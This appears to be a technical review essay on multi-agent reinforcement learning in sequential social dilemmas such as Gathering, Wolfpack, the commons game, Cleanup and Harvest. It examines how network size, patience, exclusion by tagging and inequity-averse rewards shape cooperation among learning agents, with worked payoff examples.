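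"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" attributes the effect of network size to how hard each policy is to learn. Defection is harder in Gathering because an agent can pick apples with little regard for the other player, but to tag a rival it has to track a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a wolf can chase the prey without regard to its partner but has to adjust to its partner's position to hunt jointly, so cooperation is harder. By this explanation, a larger network helps agents learn the harder policy, which leads to more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack.

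A small calculation with invented numbers shows why a payoff table can hide this. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and defecting against a cooperator pays 4. Suppose an agent facing a peaceful rival gives up 0.5 in apples while it aims and gains 1.5 if it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected payoff from trying is

$$3 - 0.5 + 1.5p$$

An agent that always hits when it tries to tag earns the 4 in the table, and one that always misses earns 2.5. Trying to tag is better than picking peacefully only if p, the chance of hitting, is above 1/3. A network too small to aim that well will learn not to use the beam, so it will look cooperative.

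Wolfpack can instead be modelled as a Stag Hunt, where a joint hunt has a payoff of 4 and hunting alone while the partner tries to cooperate has a payoff of 3. If an attempt at a joint hunt succeeds with probability q and otherwise yields nothing, it is worthwhile when 4q > 3, or q > 3/4. Again, a larger network might reach that success rate when a smaller one does not.

But this argument fails if Wolfpack is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a selfish wolf gets 3 for a joint hunt and 4 for hunting alone, it does better alone even if coordination always succeeds. The Wolfpack result is therefore easiest to explain when the game is a Stag Hunt, but Leibo and colleagues do not break down the effect of network size by type of game. They make a good case that different skills were difficult in the two games, but it is less clear that larger networks had opposite effects in games with the same payoffs.

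Leibo and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the payoffs in a matrix game can account for such differences in difficulty. Separate tables for small and large networks, with the agents' skill built into the numbers, could reproduce the behaviour, but the modeller would have to know p and q first, and those depend on what agents learn in the full game. The choice between models also matters in practice. In a real situation that resembles Gathering, peaceful behaviour is the easy default and conflict takes skill, whereas in one that resembles Wolfpack, people who fail to cooperate may simply not have learned how.

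### Patience and experience

Leibo and colleagues found that agents in both games defected more when they discounted the future less. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, such patience can sustain cooperation.

For Gathering, they suggest that tagging is a kind of investment, because an agent stops picking apples to aim and is rewarded later, when it can pick without competition. Suppose the extra apples arrive on average 30 steps after the agent starts to aim. With γ at 0.99, they count for 74 per cent of their value, but with γ at 0.9 they count for only 4 per cent, so an impatient agent has little reason to tag. Where apples were extremely plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to tag, because the apples grew back faster than one player could collect them and removing the other player brought no benefit.

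This finding does not contradict the theory of repeated games, because that theory assumes players respond to each other's past actions. These agents saw only the current view, so once an attack was over, the victim had no record of it and could not retaliate. Patience was therefore unlikely to encourage cooperation through the threat of retaliation, but it could still make a delayed gain from aggression attractive.

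In Wolfpack, the more patient wolves hunted alone more often. Leibo and colleagues give no corresponding explanation for this result, which is more puzzling. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a quick reward for a larger one later, so one might expect patience to encourage waiting. If a joint capture gives a wolf twice the reward of a lone one, and only that capture counts, waiting is worthwhile for up to 68 steps at γ = 0.99 but only 6 at γ = 0.9.

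The larger store of experience reduced defection in both games. Leibo and colleagues reason that it gave each agent more experience of the other's behaviour. They think this helped agents in Gathering avoid the beam more than aim it, and gave the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to coordinate. But a larger store also holds more outdated experience. A store of 1,000,000 steps covers about 1,000 episodes, during which the other agent may have changed its policy considerably. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) warn in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that such old data can confuse agents that learn at the same time. Leibo and colleagues' experiment does not separate the benefit of more data from the effects of old data.

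### How far the 2017 evidence goes

Leibo and colleagues used only two-player games and one learning algorithm, and they compared only two network sizes. They do not state how many times they repeated each training run or report any significance tests, so readers cannot tell how much the results would vary if the same agents were trained again from different random starting values.

Beam use is also an imperfect measure of defection. An agent may fire and miss, fire at an empty square, or fire at a rival that has been attacking it. The measure reflects both willingness to attack and skill, which matters because the explanation depends on skill. If a small network fired less, it might have found attacks unprofitable because it aimed badly, or it might never have learned what the beam was for. Data on how many shots hit the rival and how many apples the attacker gained afterwards would help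 distinguish these cases.

Another problem with the payoff tables is that they include games between policies trained in different environments. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) tested how independent learners perform with unfamiliar partners. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, then paired agents from different runs. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam, the new pairs earned 34 per cent less combined reward than the original pairs on the smallest map and 72 per cent less on the largest. In a version of Gathering without tagging, the loss was only 0.3 per cent.

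These figures partly support the 2017 explanation, since they suggest that aiming depends heavily on the other player's behaviour and picking apples depends on it little. They also cast some doubt on the payoffs for defection, because an aggressive agent may be much better at hitting the partner it trained with than at hitting a stranger. If so, the tables would understate what a defector could gain. Lanctot and colleagues used a newer learning algorithm here, but they noticed similar effects with deep Q-networks.

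Leibo and colleagues note that this kind of learning is a candidate theory of how animals form habits, so their model covers only cooperation that arises by habit, not by deliberation. In their plain-language summary, they go further and describe trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. That description fits the network-size result badly, because a fully rational player would already know how to aim a beam or coordinate a hunt, and the result depends on one of these being difficult for the agents.

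### Later versions of the two games

Later researchers have used the names Gathering and Wolfpack for games with different incentives from the originals. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) uses a version of Wolfpack in which a capture takes at least two wolves, so no wolf can defect by hunting alone. In the version of Gathering in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, so overharvesting is the main problem.

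Wang and colleagues stayed closer to the original Gathering but used a different type of learning algorithm. Apples returned after 40 steps and tagged players after 20. They trained defectors on their own rewards alone and cooperators on their own rewards plus half of the other agent's. They then blended the two policies in increments of a tenth. Each agent earned more by becoming less cooperative while its partner stayed the same, but the pair earned more when both became more cooperative. The incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma thus appeared across degrees of cooperation, even though the cooperators and defectors had trained in the same environment. They also trained a network to recognise how cooperative an agent was, which it did mainly from how often the agent fired. They did not vary the agents' network size or patience.

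The later evidence for Wolfpack is weaker. Ji, Qin and Lei (2023), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, rebuilt both games for a student project at ETH Zürich. A joint capture paid each wolf 5, compared with 1 for a lone capture, but joint captures occurred in at most about a fifth of episodes, which fits the idea that joint hunting is hard to learn. However, the students trained their agents for 14 million steps, and their networks without memory failed to learn a useful policy, unlike the 2017 networks. The project also tested a method of rewarding cooperation and did not test the effect of network size.

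*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that difficulty can prevent cooperation. Two independent learners shared a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each received 25 if they reached the stag together. An agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. Eight versions of the game kept these rewards but fixed or randomised where the agents started, where the stag started and how the stag moved. Yasir and colleagues trained agents five times in each version.

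In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they settled almost entirely on plants, earning about 4 between them when a joint hunt would have brought 50. Longer training and different learning settings did not help. Yasir and colleagues then temporarily removed the reward for plants during training and added a small penalty for each step. After the original rewards were restored, the agents continued to hunt and earned far more than agents that gathered plants.

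By the usual test, mutual hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the safer of the two, although Yasir and colleagues describe mutual foraging that way. The test assumes that the other player is equally likely to choose either option, in which case hunting brings an average of 12, compared with 2 for a plant. Hunting is better whenever the chance that the partner also hunts is above about 12 per cent, so the payoffs alone give little reason to forage. However, two untrained agents will seldom reach a moving stag at the same moment, so they probably learn from early experience that hunting is not worthwhile.

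Yasir and colleagues also tried a single controller that moved both agents to maximize their combined reward. It did poorly in the same three versions, even though there was no separate partner who might be unreliable. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the joint hunt, and that fear of an unreliable partner was not needed to explain it. The controller's results also varied widely between runs, even in the version with no randomness in the environment, so it matters that information about repeated runs is missing for the 2017 experiments.

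Random movement does not fully explain why the agents failed to learn to hunt. They did learn in a fourth version with a randomly moving stag, even though it contained more randomness than one of the versions in which they failed. In the most random version, two trained hunters also earned an average of only about 8 each, so hunting there was less valuable as well as harder to discover.

Leaving a rival alone in Gathering is easy to learn, but sharing the apples efficiently may be at least as hard as aiming a beam. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents in a version of the game. When the models received feedback on measures such as equality as well as reward, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. In the best configuration, the agents collected a total of 4.59 apples per step, compared with 1.29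 for a simple program that sent each agent to the nearest apple without firing. Leibo and colleagues had already noted that efficient cooperation in Gathering might need coordination, since two players can waste time by heading for the same apple. Gallego's ten agents all ran the same program, however, so none of them could exploit the others' restraint by choosing a different policy.

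## The commons game, where agents learned to exclude one another

In Gathering, an apple grows back after a fixed time no matter how many others the agents have picked, so they cannot exhaust the supply. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, apples grow back only near other apples, so a patch that agents pick bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. Twelve independent learners first became good enough at harvesting to strip the map. Later their harvests recovered, mainly because they had learned to shoot one another out of the way.

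### From a full patch to a bare one

The game shares much with Gathering, including the eight moves, the small deep Q-networks, the reward of 1 for an apple and the lack of any direct reward for tagging. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead instead of 15. The tagging beam is five squares wide, and a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets.

At every step, a new apple appears on an empty site with a probability that depends on how many apples stand within a distance of 2:

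| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth per step | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

In a plus-shaped patch of five sites with no other apples nearby, each site is within a distance of 2 of all the others, so every remaining apple counts toward regrowth at every empty site.

| Apples standing | Empty sites | Chance of regrowth at each | Expected new apples per step |
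|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has this patch to itself should take two apples and then pick only the new ones, so that three always remain. It would collect about 100 apples over an episode, compared with about 5 if it stripped the patch right away.

If a second agent arrives and both pick one apple per step, three apples are left after the first step, one after the second and none after the third, unless a new one grows first. The chance of that is about 13 per cent, and one extra apple would only delay depletion by a step or so.

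Restraint by one of the two would not save the patch, because the other could take whatever the first one left. When other agents are present, even the last apple is worth taking. Taking it brings a reward of 1. An agent that leaves it and picks only what grows beside it can expect 0.04 apples per step, which have a discounted value of about 4 at γ = 0.99. But if rivals have a 3 per cent chance of taking that last apple at each step, the value of waiting drops to just under 1. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a suite of test games that includes a version of this one, likewise explains that a lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple until the episode is nearly over, while an agent among others does have one. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) make the stronger, general claim that no individual can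 escape the tragedy of the commons alone, since one user's restraint has too small an effect.

### Four measures of a group

An agent's reward shows how much it picked, but not whether the apples lasted, who else got any, or how many agents were out of the game. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures for the whole group. Let N be the number of agents, T the length of the episode and R_i the total reward of agent i. Let t_i be the average step at which that agent collected its apples, and b_i the number of steps it spent out of the game after hits. For a single episode, the measures are:

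$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}, \qquad \text{equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

$$\text{sustainability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \text{peace} = \frac{NT - \sum_i b_i}{T}$$

Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With N agents, it ranges from 1/N when one agent takes everything to 1 when all earn the same. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect apples, so a steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500 and an early rush gives much less. Peace is the average number of agents in play, at most 12 here. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, divide it by N to make it a proportion.

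Two invented episodes, each with three agents and ten steps, show how one episode can score better than another on some measures and worse on others. In the first, every agent picks one apple at step 1 and another at step 2, after which no apples are left. In the second, one agent picks an apple at each of steps 2, 4, 6 and 8. The other two pick one apple each, one agent at step 3 and the other at step 7, and each spends five steps out of the game.

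| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Efficiency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sustainability | 1.5 | 5 |
| Peace | 3 | 2 |

The average reward is 2 in both episodes, so a researcher who tracked only that number could not tell a peaceful rush from a long harvest under one armed agent. The sustainability measure also has a weakness, because it records when agents pick apples rather than how many remain, and it gives each agent equal weight. An agent that finds its only apple late in the episode raises the figure even if the others stripped most of the map early.

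### Plenty, collapse and recovery

When a single agent trained alone on a small map, its returns rose steadily and it came close to the best possible route. When twelve agents trained together on a large open map, their returns followed a very different curve, which Perolat and colleagues divide into three phases.

At first the agents moved at random and picked only the apples they happened to reach, so the map stayed full of apples and efficiency was near its peak. The agents then learned to head for the densest areas. They found no benefit in using the beam and soon stopped, so peace rose, but sustainability was already falling.

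From about episode 900, the agents were picking apples faster than they could grow back. In a typical episode of this phase, they had emptied the map by about step 500. Each agent was still learning from its own reward and had become a better picker, but at the low point the group collected less than half as many apples as it had with random moves.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover at about episode 1,500. Agents had learned that when apples were scarce, shooting a rival left more for the shooter. With further training, they also fired when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer agents harvesting at once. A hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so one hit every five steps across the whole map would keep five of the twelve agents out of play.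 The remaining seven would strip a patch less easily than twelve.

The average reward therefore ended close to where it began. The early agents left apples unpicked because they were clumsy, and the late agents did so because they were constantly fighting. This difference appears in the other measures but not in the reward curve.

Perolat and colleagues tested their explanation by disabling the beam. Sustainability then ended considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode was over. This supports the idea that tagging preserved the resource, but it doesn't separate the effect of removing tagged agents from the effect of keeping the taggers busy, since agents pick fewer apples while chasing and aiming.

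The recovery may also depend on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues rebuilt the game with five agents and obtained both the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-networks, though in only one run. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a newer algorithm that learns only from recent play, also collapsed but never recovered, even after prolonged training with various settings. Caftory and colleagues suspect that once every agent is greedy, recent play contains nothing else to learn from. The deep Q-networks' store of older steps might help them recover. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use, but the later result suggests that some kinds of trial and error are not enough. A peer reviewer asked Perolat and colleagues how many runs the original curves were based on, and the published paper does not give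 the number.

### Territory and who gets it

An agent that could keep the others out of part of the map would have the same reason as a lone agent to spare the apples there. To test whether agents could learn to do this, Perolat and colleagues gave only one of the twelve agents a working beam.

The one armed agent settled in a small part of the map and shot others who came near. It generally kept the apples growing inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents roamed the rest of the map and usually stripped it. The armed agent collected more apples than the others, and the pattern appeared across training runs with different random seeds. The result shows that an agent can learn to own and look after a territory. Because only the armed agent could remove competitors, the result does not show that equally armed agents would divide a map among themselves.

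A second experiment armed all twelve agents and varied how easy each area was to defend. On the first map, walls enclosed four regions, each with a single entrance. The second map had the same walls, but the apples in one region were packed more closely and grew back faster. The third map had two more entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls. The first, third and fourth maps had the same apples in the same places, so differences in results between them came from the walls.

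Equality was lower where a region had only one entrance. An agent that learned early to hold an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Perolat and colleagues identified the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes on each map and followed its later returns. On the basic map with single entrances, its lead eventually disappeared. On the map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up. On the two maps that were harder to defend, an early lead brought no such advantage.

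The lasting case is more troubling for anyone who hopes that learning will reduce differences between agents. All twelve agents had the same abilities and learning rule, but one happened to learn first. A good defensive position and richer land then preserved the difference this created.

Territories like these also exist outside simulations. Perolat and colleagues cite lobster fisheries and laboratory games in which people divided a shared resource into areas. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues see "hints of emergent institutions" in models of this kind, meaning systems of rules, norms or beliefs that shape what individuals do. "Hints" is a fair word because the agents can't state a rule or appeal to one, and a boundary lasts only while some agent is there to fire across it.

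### Tagging is always better for the individual

Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for this game at different points in training, with tagging and non-tagging as the two options.

After 500 episodes, converting another agent from a tagger to a non-tagger lowered returns for taggers and non-taggers alike. After 3,000 episodes, if more than five agents were already non-taggers, converting one more helped the remaining taggers but hurt the other non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers had one fewer opponent shooting at them, while the non-taggers had one more competitor for the apples outside the taggers' control.

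In the late diagram, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger however many agents tagged. Tagging is therefore dominant, and the only equilibrium is for all twelve to tag. But the average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. The exact number is uncertain because one peer reviewer thought the curve looked higher at six non-taggers, but Perolat and colleagues kept seven in the published version. Either way, the group did best with a mix, even though a non-tagger in it could have earned more by tagging.

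This makes it hard to call either option "cooperate". If peaceful agents are the cooperators, agents have a clear temptation to defect. But an eighth peaceful agent lowers the group's total, so the game fails the stricter test of Willis and colleagues, which requires every extra cooperator to raise the total. If taggers are the cooperators instead, a sixth one also lowers the total, and nobody has a motive to defect, because tagging is already the best choice for each agent. The group does best with a mixture of peaceful agents and taggers, so neither label describes an agent's contribution to the total.

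The diagram also omits how carefully an agent picks apples. Its non-taggers are agents that cannot tag, and they may be stripping every patch they find.

### Does exclusion count as cooperation?

Beam use was a reasonable sign of defection in Gathering, where removing a rival only transfers apples from one agent to another. In the commons game, it also removes a harvester from an overused resource. The shooter still acts for its own benefit, but the apples left unpicked speed up regrowth for whoever harvests next.

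In the Gathering paper, Leibo and colleagues measured defection by beam use, but they suggested that in games with renewable resources, sustainable policies should count as cooperating and unsustainable ones as defecting. In the experiment with one armed agent, that agent is the only defector among twelve when judged by beam use, but the only cooperator when judged by sustainability, because the eleven peaceful agents stripped the rest of the map.

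Later researchers also interpret the recovery differently. Caftory and colleagues write that in its last phase agents harvest more sustainably and balance immediate reward against preservation. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors and denies that the agents restrained themselves voluntarily. Wu's reading fits the open-map evidence better, since peace fell as the apples recovered and sustainability was much lower without the beam. Restraint did matter inside the armed agent's territory, but there it was in that agent's own interest.

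Good results for the group are weak evidence of concern for others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compared several learning methods in Commons Harvest, a later version of the game. The method that gave the worst-off agent its highest return only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about the others. The paper therefore does not treat high welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

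Tagging is more accurately called "exclusion" than "cooperation". The social dilemmas in which researchers study cooperation involve giving up an individual gain for a shared one. A tagger gives up a few apples while aiming in return for a larger expected harvest later, and the agent it hits loses out. Tagging does help the resource survive, and the group harvests more than it did during the collapse, so tagging would often count as cooperation if the word meant any behaviour that leaves a group better off. But "exclusion" also reflects the drawbacks, which are lower peace and, where territory is easy to defend, lower equality.

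Agents could also save the apples without fighting. *Melting Pot 2.0* notes that they could in principle take turns harvesting, with just as high a return and less inequality. Its developers had never seen agents learn this spontaneously, and their main score, the average return per agent, would not have rewarded the more equal division. Caftory and colleagues obtained restraint by changing the agents' rewards. They trained a network to predict rewards from comparisons between whole episodes, ranked by the group's efficiency. In one version, the network learned to give less reward for picking an isolated apple than for picking one with neighbours, and agents trained on its predictions escaped the collapse. When they ranked episodes by peace as well as efficiency, peace improved without reducing efficiency. Conflict was therefore the solution that agents in the original experiment found when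 each learned only from its own apples, but it was not necessary to keep the trees alive.

### A choice between "restrain" and "take"

A model with two moves, "restrain" and "take", would predict that everyone takes and the resource collapses, because an agent gets all of the benefit of an extra apple and bears only part of the damage. This happened among the agents moving on the grid between about episodes 900 and 1,500.

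The small model describes the agents less well before and after the collapse. It has no category for the early agents, who left the apples standing because they hadn't yet learned to take them efficiently. During the recovery, a researcher who could describe agents only as cooperating or defecting would probably conclude from the healthy apples and high harvest that most agents had learned to restrain themselves. The researcher might then recommend encouraging restraint, when the agents had in fact reduced the number of harvesters by force.

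A modeller could add "exclude" as a third move and choose payoffs that reproduce the recovery. Perolat and colleagues did something similar with their Schelling diagrams, but they knew which two options to use because they had already seen in training which behaviour mattered. Their payoffs also came from simulation, and changed between episode 500 and episode 3,000 although the rules stayed the same.

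How much the agents discovered for themselves is debatable. Perolat and colleagues count it as a strength that exclusion was learned, not assumed. Yet they put the beam in the game, and in one experiment they decided which agent could use it. The agents learned when to fire, where to stay and whom to keep out. Perolat and colleagues also argued that the beam was more realistic than the fines used in experiments with people, because it acts within the game and not just on the scores. A peer reviewer did not see why one was more realistic than the other, and suspected that a much simpler learner than a deep network would have been enough. Using a beam instead of a fine does affect the result, since a fine that left its victim free to keep harvesting would not have directly reduced the number of harvesters.

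## Cleanup and Harvest, where the harm from defection arrives late

The beam in the commons game saved apples by taking harvesters out of play. Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a fine, which leaves its target free to keep picking. An agent that hits another loses 1 point of reward and the target loses 50, while a miss carries no penalty. Agents therefore need another way to preserve the apples. In Cleanup and Harvest, the two games that Hughes and colleagues built, groups of five independent learners failed to find one until the researchers changed the learners' rewards.

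### Two ways to lose the apples

In both games an apple is worth 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares.

Harvest is a variant of the commons game. At each step, an apple grows back on an empty site with a probability of 0.05 if there are three or more apples within a distance of 2. The probability is 0.02 with two apples nearby, 0.005 with one and zero with none. All five agents therefore have to limit how many apples they pick, especially where apples are sparse.

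In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and waste collects in a river elsewhere on the map. New waste appears with a probability of 0.5 per step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40 per cent. Each episode starts with the river just past this point, so nobody earns any reward until someone cleans. Cleaning brings no reward, and it works only at short range, as *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) notes, so a cleaner has to leave the field.

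Anyone rebuilding Cleanup should be careful with the formula for apple growth. Hughes and colleagues give the probability of new apples as 0.125x, where x is the river's saturation with waste, but this would make apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest. Their verbal description fits 0.125(1 − x) instead.

Hughes and colleagues forced agents to cooperate in Harvest or to free-ride in Cleanup, and used the resulting Schelling diagrams to confirm that both games met the N-player definition of a social dilemma. The diagrams are good evidence that the group would gain from cooperation and that individuals have a motive to defect, so the learners did not fail simply because there was nothing to gain.

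Hughes and colleagues also call the games intertemporal, meaning that a defecting policy earns the most over any short enough period. The diagrams show average returns, not when rewards arrive, so they do not test this. But the rules make it plausible, because an agent earns nothing while it cleans or leaves an apple alone.

### Why patience is not enough

An agent might fail to cooperate because defection earns it more reward. It might also fail to learn that restraint would earn it more, because the benefit comes too long after the decision. This second problem is called temporal credit assignment, and it arises from how the learning algorithm works.

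The agents use an actor-critic method called A3C. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates the return the agent can expect from what it currently sees. After each move, the algorithm adds up the rewards from the next k steps and relies on the critic for everything later:

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Here V(o) is the critic's estimate after observation o. If A is positive, the move turned out better than expected and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it.

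Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can take an apple now, or leave it and collect one extra apple after 40 steps, another after 80 and a third after 120. With γ at 0.99, the three later apples are worth 0.67 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 1.42 now, so the agent should leave the first one. But if k is 20, the sum of rewards includes the 1 from picking and ends before any of the later apples arrives. Leaving the apple then looks better only if the critic's estimate for the fuller patch is already at least 1.22 higher than for the thinner one. The true difference after 20 steps is 1.73, so the critic must have learned about 71 per cent of it.

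That is hard to learn because apples grow back at random, four other agents may take them first, and those agents keep changing their policies. The agent has also made more than a hundred other moves by the time the third apple appears. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation depended on whether a player valued later rounds enough. This agent values later rewards enough, but it has no reliable evidence of how its choice affected them.

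### Guilt and envy as rewards

Hughes and colleagues tried to give agents an earlier signal. They started from Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which people dislike unequal payoffs and compare everyone's payoff after a single choice. In a Markov game, agents earn rewards at different moments, so a comparison at one step would mostly reflect who had just picked an apple. Each agent therefore has a running total of its rewards, in which older rewards count less, and every agent can observe all the totals.

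The formula that Hughes and colleagues printed has errors in its indices. Demir and colleagues give a clean version, which can be written more compactly as:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

$$\text{learning reward}_i = r_i^t - \alpha \times \text{behind}_i - \beta \times \text{ahead}_i$$

The first line updates agent i's running total of rewards, e, in which old rewards fade at a rate set partly by λ. The second line gives the reward the agent learns from. "Behind" is the average, over all other agents, of how far each one's total exceeds agent i's, counting zero for any agent that is not ahead. "Ahead" is the same average for agent i's own leads. The α term penalises an agent for being behind others and the β term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as reductionist models of envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

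*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used γλ = 0.975 as the rate of fading in the same two games. In an example with this rate, agent A picks an apple in Cleanup when three agents are in the orchard and two are at the river.

| Agent | Total before | Reward | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the orchard | 4 | 1 | 4.9 |
| B and C, in the orchard | 4 | 0 | 3.9 |
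| D and E, at the river | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is ahead of B and C by 1 each and of D and E by 4.9 each, an average lead of 2.95. Guilt therefore subtracts 0.05 × 2.95, or about 0.15, from A's reward, so A learns from 0.85 instead of 1. E is behind the other four by an average of 3.175. If E is averse to being behind, envy subtracts 5 × 3.175, or about 15.9, from its reward in a single step.

The guilt penalty applies at every step, so it adds up even though it looks weak by comparison. An agent that picks an apple every ten steps has an average running total of about 4. If two of the four other agents have totals of 0 and the other two have the same total as the agent, guilt subtracts 0.1 per step, which cancels the whole reward from picking.

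Hughes and colleagues make a similar argument in general terms. Let d be a defector's short-term payoff, c the smaller payoff of a cooperator, p the share of others who cooperate, and b the weight on guilt. A defector's payoff then becomes

$$d - b\,(d-c)\,p$$

while a cooperator still gets c. Cooperation is therefore better when bp > 1. Hughes and colleagues require only that the weight be positive, but unless b is above 1, defection remains at least as good even if everyone else cooperates. The running total makes up the difference. It multiplies a steady gap in rewards by 1/(1 − γλ), which is 40 here, so a β of 0.05 acts like a b of 2. Guilt then makes cooperation worthwhile in the short term once more than half of the others cooperate.

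### Which penalty helped in which game

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (aversion to being ahead) | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| Envy (aversion to being behind) | No improvement | Larger improvement, with heavy losses to fines |

In Cleanup, an agent with the guilt penalty can reduce that penalty by cleaning, because cleaning gives the others more apples. Groups in which all five agents had the penalty found solutions in which two agents cleaned regularly. Envy doesn't steer E toward cleaning in the same way. E could narrow the gap by returning to the orchard or fining A, but neither removes waste.

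In Harvest, cooperation means leaving apples alone, and Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt is a noisy signal for this because it depends on where the apples are. Envy worked better because it led agents to fine others who were taking too much. A single agent with the envy penalty, among four without it, was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Guilt helped only when most of the group had it, since agents without it could rely on the others to cooperate.

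Each fine that hits an agent destroys 51 units of reward, the equivalent of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient. A researcher who counted only the apples the agents ate would have missed most of this loss.

Hughes and colleagues then tested whether the timing of the penalties mattered. When they delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest, the benefits disappeared. A short delay hardly alters the total penalty over an episode, so a payoff table would barely change, but the delay kept agents that learn by trial and error from learning to cooperate.

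The test supports the idea that inequity aversion helps with credit assignment, but its result has another possible explanation. A delayed guilt penalty may reach an agent after it has gone to the river, and so discourage it from cleaning. Some of the damage may therefore come from this misleading signal as well as from the loss of a helpful one.

### Does the model assume what it sets out to explain?

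Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of inequality to see what this preference, already observed in people, would do in a more complex environment. They did not claim to explain where the dislike came from, so their finding that the agents cooperated is not circular. In laboratory dictator games, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, most people offer between 10 and 50 per cent. Hughes and colleagues built a small version with apples, in which agents with the guilt penalty gave some away at their own expense and purely selfish agents did not.

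The penalty also does not contain the solution to either game, since it has no term for rivers or sparse patches. A dislike of inequality does not guarantee cooperation either, because envy did not help in Cleanup. The objection is stronger against the values of α and β, which the researchers chose by searching for good results, and against the choice of how many agents have the penalty.

Wang and colleagues tried to let the preference evolve instead of picking it by hand. Each agent's extra reward came from a tiny neural network that took everyone's recent or expected rewards as inputs. Agents learned their policies within a lifetime, while selection changed the reward networks over a longer period.

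Evolutionary theory predicts that this will not produce altruism if agents meet at random and selection favours individual success. Wang and colleagues therefore either matched cooperative agents with one another, or gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return. They report that the second method resolved the dilemmas without a hand-designed preference. This answers part of the objection, but a modeller who selects for group success has still built concern for the group into the system through the selection rule.

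The 2018 agents could also see one another's rewards directly, which people cannot. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent instead learns to predict its own rewards and applies that model to what it sees others do. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. This method included an estimate of future returns. Without one, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than the others, even if it is about to benefit from new apples. In the main tests, however, the same events brought every agent the same reward, which makes it much easier for an agent to estimate others' rewards from its own.

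### Unequal agents

Inequity aversion relies on a difference in rewards being a sign that someone is defecting. Demir and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their version of Harvest, five agents received a reward of 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5, and the beam removed its target for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine.

Under the usual inequity-aversion formula, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried social value orientation, another method that rewards agents for keeping their own returns close to the group's. With this method, both types fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap.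 But low-reward agents were also the more aggressive type when trained without any social reward, so unequal rewards can lead to aggression even without a fairness rule.

The proposed correction rescales rewards, as in Demir and colleagues' prison example, but uses the range of running totals that each agent has had so far:

$$\text{corrected total} = \frac{\text{current total} - \text{lowest so far}}{\text{highest so far} - \text{lowest so far}}$$

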